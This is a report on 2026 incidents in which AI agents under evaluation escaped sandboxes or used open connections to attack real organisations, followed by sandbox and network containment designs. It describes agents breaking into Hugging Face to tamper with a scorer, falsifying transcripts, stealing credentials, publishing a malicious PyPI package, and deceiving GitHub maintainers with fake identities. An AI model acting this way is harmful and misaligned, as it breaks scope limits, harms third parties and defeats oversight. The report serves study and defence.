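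### Inside Hugging Face

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing, and posted them to the board. Hugging Face has production workers that automatically process uploaded datasets, and early on July 11 an agent got one of them to return private information, including credentials. That afternoon an agent ran the first command on one of these workers. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system.

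By July 13 the models had run code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, but the change never went into production.

Some of Hugging Face's internal limits worked. One GPT-5.6 agent used a worker's credentials to request secrets from the wider cluster, and the request failed because those credentials covered only one machine. This slowed that agent, but others had found credentials with broader rights.

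Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and had checked its published software and found it clean. Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its models on July 20.

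The attack had mostly faded before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, had stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended these runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack, so the agents' stopping is poor evidence that containment worked.

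### The compromise of OpenAI's own systems

Meanwhile, on July 13, agents regained administrator control of the store and took the key it uses to sign access credentials. On July 19, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape the container the store ran in. They took over the underlying machine and then gained administrator control of a research cluster, where they obtained credentials that gave access to 956 stored secrets. Some of these secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and an intruder who holds them may be able to interfere with the monitoring.

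In a separate run that day, agents from a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to gain administrator access again. OpenAI had not trained this model to continue anyone's attack. The agents needed no hidden foothold, because ending a run does not remove what its agents have left in a shared service such as this store.

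OpenAI says these actions played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. However, they led OpenAI to discover the break-in, because the alert that prompted its investigation was about the store's credentials, not the traffic to Hugging Face.

| Boundary | Its purpose | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Separate container for each run | Keep each agent's work inside its own run | Agents met in the store that the runs shared, and some also broke out of their containers |
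| Package store | Supply software without letting sandboxes contact public sites | The store could reach the internet and agents made it do so for them |
| Web cache | Allow limited browsing under central rules | In May, agents used it to write to Hugging Face |
| Rebuilt store | Close the known flaws and shut agents out | Agents found other flaws in the same software |
| Direct outbound block | Refuse connections from the sandbox to the internet | It held on July 9, but did not cover requests sent by the store |
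| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Process uploads without exposing other systems | Agents ran commands on the workers and found credentials that opened other systems |
| Container around the store | Keep a compromised store from affecting the machine beneath it | On July 19 agents got through to that machine and then to the cluster |

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

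Most of the agents that OpenAI had launched never found the board. Of the 533 agents active on it during the attack, over 90% joined in. Only about 20% of active agents were taking part before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share then climbed quickly. This was closer to hundreds of agents copying a few decisions than to hundreds of agents independently deciding to attack a company.

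The board also let agents do things that none could have done alone. They divided the work by specialty, and one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents took risks that made no sense for their own tasks. The scoring program ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so an agent could not use anything it learned from its own scoring. The board made it possible for an agent to end its run early as an experiment so that others could use the results. One experiment revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

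This effort was aimed mainly at the scorer. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out from published material how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read about the AI judge in the *ExploitGym* paper. Many had tasks that could not be solved with the intended flaw, so they expected the judge to fail them even with the right flag. Much of their collective work therefore went into trying to fool or tamper with the judge. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the judge worked.

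OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such judge and checked only the flag. The agents could have submitted the flag they had on the first night and received full marks.

To measure motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The labelling agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, and an interest in task solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When asked to pick one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They also note that the two motives overlap, since an agent might look at other runs to see how the scorer had treated them. The finding that nearly every agent was interested in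 the scorer therefore seems fairly secure, but the 60-to-30 split is much less certain.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the motive differently. Its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, and its technical report also says the agents were looking for solutions. Yet the same post describes agents that had held the correct flag for days and kept attacking Hugging Face because of the check they imagined. The two accounts largely match on what the agents did but differ on which motive came first.

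Test designers could remove much of the agents' reason to escape by keeping solutions off the internet, if the agents mainly wanted those solutions. It would not do that if the agents mainly wanted to get past the scorer, because an agent that already had the answer still saw a reason to break into a company. The published evidence, including OpenAI's own examples, better supports the second reading.

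OpenAI's explanation is also broader, citing four patterns of misaligned behaviour that combined: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. In one example of the last pattern, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to channels nobody had approved.

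The technical report calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. It may have been an outlier in scale, but the agents that first probed the store in May were doing fairly ordinary tasks, filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

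### What the agents knew, and what they hid

The agents could tell that they were acting outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent deciding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test, and many agents wrote in their chains of thought that it was out of scope. A few refused to take part, but more often an objection changed only a detail of the attack. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agents didn't send the email, but they continued to attack the company's servers.

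Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some agents said that reporting was not their task or that they saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Several hundred agents saw a crime in progress, and even its most effective critics objected only on the message board. This matters for the design of any test with many agents, because the presence of other agents is sometimes treated as a safeguard.

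Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, again to deceive the imagined judge. An agent that controlled the virtual machine around its container could interfere with the service that ran its commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied. All of the entries they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. The agents did not seem to disguise their chains of thought, and the investigators could often read there exactly what an agent was trying to fake.

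OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors see a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, a record that passes through a machine the agent can take over is weak evidence of what the agent did. To be trustworthy, a log has to sit outside that machine, as the direct outbound block did.

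### No single control

OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several independent, overlapping controls for each security objective, some to prevent an attack and others to detect it or limit the damage.

Independence is the harder requirement, and OpenAI's barriers did not meet it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two barriers. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of getting past both is 1 in 10,000. If both rely on the same service, an agent that takes over that service gets past both, and the second barrier adds almost no protection. OpenAI had separated its runs from each other and cut them off from the internet, but both barriers made an exception for the package store. Agents met through the store and got out through it, and on July 19 they also used it to get into OpenAI's own cluster.

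Another barrier in front of the sandbox would not have fixed this if it made the same exception. A designer has to assume that an agent completely controls each service the sandbox can reach, then work out what the agent could reach from that service.

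## What went wrong in the incidents where no sandbox was broken?

OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting software flaws. In other incidents that AI developers and AISI disclosed from July 2026 onwards, agents attacked real companies and people over connections that were already open. Anthropic and OpenAI both had such cases in evaluations that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built, where a mistake had left the connection open. AISI had opened its connection deliberately.

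### Told that they were offline

Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the network, and neither knew the connection was open. The task was the usual capture-the-flag exercise. No prompt listed which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Claude worked alone in each run for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

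The six runs in the July report affected only three organisations because four of them repeated the same exercise and attacked the same company. The fourth incident, from January 2026, added a seventh run.

Anthropic explained in its fuller assessment in September that the way out differed between exercises. Claude Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access. Claude Mythos 5 found credentials during its exercise that gave it access. An unreleased research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had internet access. A tester who checked only the agent's container could have missed this last route. In a hacking exercise, the tester wants the agent to take over the targets, and once it does, it can reach whatever they can reach.

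### How four models treated a real target

In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional company nearly the same name as a real one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely and came across the real company's website. It noted in its chain of thought that the site and its users were real, but carried on. It downloaded user records, deleted an account, and stopped only when the site's back end no longer responded. The model recognised that the system was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason.

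Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model, which said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that it had none. Replays with edited evidence also pointed to permission. Opus 4.7 acted against the site in 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

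Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was meant for the fictional company to install. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to scan them. One scanner leaked its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the live database of the company that ran it.

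Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing a package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it was using was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It took more than 1,300 further actions to publish the package, most of them spent trying to get a PyPI account. When scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise.

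Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence that the systems were real. It showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package it almost never did.

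In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, adding signs of a real system raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

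It is unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described those surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

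The research model lost its target when the evaluation environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it reached the internet and ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook some unrelated systems for those of other competitors, and broke into one company. Later it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

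In July, Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign because the research model was the newest of the three then under discussion. Its later replays weaken that reading: when Anthropic restarted the run from the moment of recognition and let it continue for up to 10 actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of 10 actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would more likely than not stop within about 130 actions, but it could do a lot of damage in that time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

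In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It realised the task had become impossible and issued a command to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to end the task seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected credentials and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it usually called the machines part of the exercise and never questioned whether it had permission to attack them.

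These runs are too few, and their tasks too varied, to rank the models by, but the models' reasons for continuing differed. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and assumed it had permission, while Mythos 5 concluded that nothing was real. Anthropic has since withdrawn its July statement that Claude attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

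### Internet access as part of the test

AISI's evaluation ran from July 25 to July 28 and compared an existing cyber range with a new one. The prompt listed the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. According to OpenAI, whose model was among the seven tested, AISI did not tell the agents which uses of the open internet were allowed.

In the 10 affected runs, AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained supply-chain attack, which AISI later replayed.

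That agent had searched the internet for words related to the exercise and found a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It apparently mistook the project for one connected with its task, and submitted malicious code disguised as a fix for a crash. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced parts of AISI's technical report on his blog, shows how the agent then pressured the project's two maintainers by writing to them under invented identities. It also created a second GitHub account, posing as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong with the code.

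When a member of the public warned on the project's page that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It planned to wait a few minutes before having the second account support the denial, so that the two accounts would not look coordinated, and then thanked that account for its "independent verification". It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

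The agent did all this to capture a flag in a simulated network. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone, and no step in the intended solution involved a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues, whose investigation included AISI's replays, found that the agent called the people it was deceiving "personas" in its chain of thought. Depending on the model, in 43–89% of the replays where it continued the attack, it never considered in its chain of thought that it might harm real people or systems.

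When Anthropic replayed the incident from the middle or later stages of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of cases, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5% of cases.

AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the machines did not isolate the runs from each other, because every agent could reach GitHub, where one agent left the accounts and instructions that later agents used. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. GitHub served the same purpose for these agents as the package store had for OpenAI's, but AISI did not control GitHub and needed its help to remove what the agents had left.

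GPT-5.6 Sol also made a server in its own environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the test range. The arrangement did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

### What limited the harm

AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, mainly because people outside AISI were careful. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. The member of the public who suspected the code ran it only in an isolated environment built for running suspicious code. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, so the attack did reach a stranger's system. AISI's general security monitoring later detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

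AISI acknowledges that several cases were near misses that depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent. A busier maintainer might have accepted the change.

Anthropic's incidents did more damage. Claude obtained credentials and data from two companies, and a third party's private information was exposed in the January case. Factors outside the evaluation again did most to limit the harm. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the systems that installed it apparently belonged to companies whose business involves handling malware. The same package could have done much more harm on ordinary programmers' machines.

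Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible but do not fully explain them, because agents in most of the runs had the same access and took no out-of-scope action that AISI found.

### The cases at OpenAI and Meta

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during capture-the-flag exercises after being told they could not. The name of a fictional target had again matched a real domain. An OpenAI model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account on August 4, Irregular's audit was still under way and had so far found no effects beyond the site's own data.

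This closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, and it came from the same testing environment that produced incidents for other developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the website, so it is unclear whether the two models attacked the same company, though Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Either way, the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are not independent evidence of how often such mistakes occur, because one supplier's error can affect every developer that uses its environments. Similarly, one flaw in OpenAI's package store affected every sandbox connected to it.

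AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists a Meta case alongside those at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI. It cites an August 5 Reuters story relaying a report by The Information that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. It is unclear from the reference whether the model broke through a barrier or used an open connection, so the table below omits the case.

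### Sorting the cases

| Case | Kind of failure | How the agent described its target | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Connection left open by mistake | A real company, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the site stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 on PyPI | Connection left open by mistake | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Anthropic's research model | Connection left open by mistake | Simulated, and later real | The model ended its attack |
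| Early Opus 4.6 | Connection left open by mistake | Part of the exercise | The run used up its budget |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Connection left open by mistake | Apparently part of the exercise | Not stated |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Misuse of access granted on purpose | Simulated people | The maintainer refused the code, and the run later timed out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Misuse of access granted on purpose | Not stated | The set-up failed, and the evaluation ended |
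| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Technical barriers broken | A real company outside the task | Most runs stopped for an unrelated reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |

The runs in Anthropic's four incidents ended when they reached a limit, when they lost access or, in one case, when the model changed course. None ended because a tester noticed the activity.

Across the different kinds of failure, many of the agents had a task they could not complete as intended. The research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target. At AISI, a fault in some prompts led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks they could not solve with the intended flaw. However, some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are not the whole explanation.

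A working way to give up might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and told the model that using it carried no penalty. The model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In replays that began later, when the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within 10 turns only 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times.

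Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's most worrying case and AISI's, and its training offers a partial explanation. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, but only one practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it has not found a single root cause.

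### Where containment would have made a difference

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders whatever the model believes. This matters most when the model thinks it is in a simulation, because it then sees less reason for caution. Mythos 5 entered a company's database, and the effect on that company was the same whether the model was mistaken, biased or insincere.

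Telling the models that they were offline probably made matters worse. If they had been offline, everything they could reach would have been part of the exercise, so the prompt gave Claude a reason to dismiss evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic has said that Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told about the internet connection.

Better instructions would also have helped, but over a long run they are less dependable than a barrier. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. An instruction at the start might work better because the model would not yet have committed to a plan. Still, the PyPI run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and a network rule would have applied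 equally to all of them.

Even if the network had been closed, as Anthropic thought it was, the models might still have tried to get out, so the barrier would have needed to withstand deliberate attempts. Anthropic later built simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the released Opus 4.6 in 56% and Opus 4.7 in 48%. The newer Opus 5 did so in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are not typical of ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to tempt the models, but in the incidents, models had also run out of legitimate ways to proceed.

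Anthropic already planned complete isolation, so assuming an escape attempt would have left the basic plan unchanged but led somebody to check more carefully that the isolation existed. A tester who expects an attempt has reason to try to get out before the agent does, both from its container and from every machine it might take over. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

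AISI had to assume that an agent would misuse the access it was given, and limit that access to what the task required. Planning only for a sandbox escape would have led AISI to strengthen its virtual machines, which had already worked. The agents needed to download tools, but not to open accounts, send emails or submit code to strangers. Allowing downloads while blocking those other actions is harder than closing a connection, because an agent can use a site like GitHub both to download software and to deceive people.

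## How are the sandbox and its network built when an attempt is assumed?

AISI's sandboxing toolkit for Inspect, released in August 2025, lets testers choose how strong each sandbox should be. It supports Docker containers, virtual machines and larger groups of containers run under Kubernetes (software that starts and stops containers across many machines). A written protocol helps testers match the sandbox to the evaluation, and AISI intended technical leads and the senior staff responsible for the risk to decide case by case. At the time, AISI was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that might attack their own sandboxes. AISI also helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit.

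After the incidents of July 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic began building test environments on the assumption that the model will attack. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and that it needed several.

Following one command through the layers shows what they do. Suppose an agent in an offline evaluation issues a command to download a list of British birds from a public website. The request is harmless, but it should fail. At each step, a designer who assumes an escape attempt asks what the agent could reach if the protection there failed. No single organisation has described every step, so the route below combines published designs from several.

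### The harness

The model's request first reaches the harness, which in AISI's design sits outside the sandbox and passes the download command in. This keeps the scorer, the log and the keys for calling the model out of the sandbox, where the agent's commands run.

OpenAI's agents showed in July why the separation matters. Some falsified their own transcripts. On July 19, according to OpenAI, an agent replaced the programs that received connections to its test target, which gave it control of a part of the evaluation that other agents were connecting to.

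The harness still has to read the sandbox's output, which an agent can influence. AISI warned in 2025 that agents might use this channel to attack Inspect's own code, and said it was considering how to respond. Because the harness runs outside the sandbox, a successful attack would bypass even a strong sandbox. The agent could then use anything on the harness's machine, and only the isolation around that machine would still contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) may cover this case, since it requires strong sandboxes for software that a model's output could compromise, as well as for model-generated code.

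Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to allow the test environment only one outside connection by default, to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside the environment. With Inspect, the sandbox doesn't need even this connection, because the harness makes the API calls.

### The virtual machine

The download command then runs inside the sandbox. If the sandbox is only a container, a kernel flaw could expose the host machine and every other container on it. OpenAI's agents escaped from containers on July 9 and July 19.

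On July 20, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in micro-VMs, which the technology news site The Stack describes as stripped-down virtual machines. OpenAI's new architecture requires virtual-machine sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted model code.

AISI already used virtual machines in its July evaluation, and they held. When AISI tests whether agents can break out of containers, it puts each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out is still confined. Anthropic says it has moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to "more robust isolation". It does not name the type, but it also says it is testing its "virtualization stack", which suggests virtual machines.

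METR offers testers a "strict" setting, which uses either a virtual machine with hardware isolation or gVisor, depending on the installation. The Stack notes that an attacker might break gVisor first and then the host behind it. Breaking both is harder than attacking the host's kernel directly, but both steps are still attacks on software.

If the hypervisor fails, the agent gains the host and probably the other virtual machines on it. Designers have reason to plan for this, because OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of the company's own red-teaming agents. After such an escape, the only controls left are network controls that the host cannot change, such as the block that held against OpenAI's agent on July 9.

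### Credentials within reach

Before sending a request out of the sandbox, the agent can use anything it finds inside. Some of that may be information nobody meant to provide. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. Credentials are more dangerous because they give the agent access to other systems.

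On June 26, OpenAI's agents used their shared package-store credential as the starting point for gaining administrator control. Removing the credential from new runs was not enough. OpenAI reports that an agent created message folders in the rebuilt store without logging in. Removing an agent's credential helps only if the service rejects requests made without one.

Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Standing access means rights that an account holds all the time, even when it isn't using them. OpenAI is also reducing standing access. Anthropic's internal services must also verify each other's identity before they communicate.

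*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for testers that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it does little against an agent that can issue new ones, as OpenAI's agents could once they had the store's signing key. After that, the agents were limited only by which systems the store's administrator could reach, and the administrator could reach too many.

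### Two network barriers

The request for the bird list now meets the sandbox's own network rule, which should refuse it. METR's platform goes further in some cases. When a strict sandbox runs on Nitro, Amazon's virtual-machine technology, and uses no network, METR by default gives it no network card. Testers then can't open a connection by getting a rule wrong, because the sandbox has no device to connect with. (A minor side effect is that nothing keeps the sandbox's clock correct.)

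When a sandbox does have a network device, the sandbox's protection depends on the settings. In Anthropic's incidents, somebody had left the connection open and there was no second barrier, so a request like this one would have succeeded.

OpenAI isolates high-risk workloads from the network both at the sandbox and in the infrastructure of the surrounding cluster. Both layers restrict internal destinations as well as external ones, which matters because an agent may be able to do harm, or find another way out, without contacting the internet directly. AISI, which worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on its changes, blocks outbound traffic both inside the sandbox and at the cloud network. Whether an evaluation should have internet access at all is a separate decision about test design.

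The outer barrier also helps in cyber evaluations, where an agent is supposed to take over other machines. Anthropic's research model got out through its target machines. A rule at the edge of the whole test network would have stopped the model if those machines were behind that rule.

Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Its wider security effort began in April, and most of it came before the July disclosures. That effort would not have prevented the incidents, because they happened on a partner's systems. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company writes, adding that third-party evaluations were the worst gap. In its new rules for partners, it therefore asks for a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and for a check of that configuration before every evaluation.

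If the inner rule fails, the outer one should still block the request. If both fail, the agent reaches the public internet, and outsiders depend on their own defences and on whoever is watching the run.

### Services that many sandboxes share

Even when both barriers refuse the request, the agent may be able to ask another machine to fetch the bird list, as OpenAI's agents did with the package store. After July 20, OpenAI blocked access to the store and then removed it from the research environment. It also deleted the private links between that environment and the web cache, which agents had used in May to write to Hugging Face.

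The store was also dangerous because it supplied the machines used in tests. On July 9, agents got it to save their own substitute under the name of a trusted image, the packaged copy of a system that a test machine starts from. Any test target that OpenAI then started from that image would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A network rule that checks only outbound traffic would not detect this kind of attack, because the harmful file arrives from a trusted internal source.

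OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain. Anthropic has retired some shared internal services, which it has not named. But agents still need something to supply them with software and documents.

OpenAI's August design kept one such supplier, a service that stores copies of internet content. High-risk workloads could use it only where a specific workflow needed it. Other research workloads could also use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approved the case. This improves on a store that nearly every run could reach. However, a service that can fetch live pages must have an outside connection, so an agent that took it over might be one step from the internet, as agents in the package store were. The design therefore depends on limits around the service. OpenAI says it has built its controls so that compromising one workload or one supporting service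 is not enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.

In October OpenAI went further and said it would cut off internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It describes its new environments as offline. Soon after the attack, security experts had suggested that ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the models most capable of hacking, and that testing might need a fully separate environment (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Taking the environment offline removes the need to decide which websites are safe to allow, but it does not by itself isolate runs from each other, since OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an internal service.

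### Boundaries that a workload cannot alter

An agent that cannot send a request past the outer barrier might try to change the barrier. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which receive traffic and pass it to other machines. This potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to traffic from the internet. A block on outbound connections is not designed to prevent agents from adding an entrance to the network, as these agents did.

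The next day, OpenAI added controls to stop anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers. More broadly, its new architecture is designed to prevent any workload or compromised service from modifying its own network boundary or opening a new path outwards. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these restrictions. OpenAI's stated goal is that even an agent that takes over a whole cluster should have few or no routes out.

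A boundary that agents cannot alter can still change through human error. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap, so it wants to test its boundaries repeatedly, using its own models as attackers. Anthropic requires a check of each sandbox before an evaluation, which addresses the same problem but would miss a change made during the run. If the outer boundary fails, the request for the bird list reaches the website, and the organisation has to notice the connection and stop the run.

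### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

A shared weakness also limits how much protection further layers can add. Suppose each of *n* layers fails independently with probability *q*, and there is a probability *c* of a single event that defeats every layer at once, such as the takeover of a service they all trust. The probability that an agent gets through every layer is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

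As an invented example, if *q* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, two layers leave a chance of about 0.11%. A third layer lowers it only to about 0.10%, and no number of further layers can bring it below 0.1%. Keeping two layers and removing the common weakness lowers the chance to 0.01%, one-eleventh of the original figure.

OpenAI made this second kind of change when it removed the package store. Placing one network barrier at the sandbox and another in the wider infrastructure also helps, because a mistake in the sandbox's settings won't necessarily affect the firewall outside it.

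Putting barriers in separate locations does not guarantee that they are independent, though. If one administrator credential can change the settings of every barrier, an agent that steals it can defeat them all. This is realistic, because on July 19 OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for two cloud services, one that manages identities and access and one that stores secrets.

The layers also don't fail independently, because the agent's ability affects its chance of getting past each one. An agent that has just broken out of a virtual machine is probably more capable than the average agent that started the test, or has a larger budget, so it is likely to have a higher than average chance of getting past the next barrier. Multiplying escape rates estimated from separate tests of each barrier will therefore make the combination look safer than it is.

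Instructions and alignment training can also fail together, because both depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic lists explicit boundaries in the prompt among the layers of protection it had lacked, but a model that finds an excuse to set aside its training may use the same excuse to set aside its instructions. The Australian guidance warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends that they first work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, which could also reveal when two protections depend on the same thing.

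### What each organisation has finished

The three organisations have published different amounts of detail, and some of their announcements describe plans. OpenAI's late-August technical report lists several measures under "Changes made" but describes them as still in progress. For example, it says outbound access "is being restricted". In its October statement, the company says it has strengthened containment and describes the return to frontier training.

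| Organisation | In place | Still under way when last described | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Virtual machines for high-risk evaluations; outbound blocks in the sandbox and at the cloud network | Security work beyond the first phase, which it completed around the start of October | The exact network rules |
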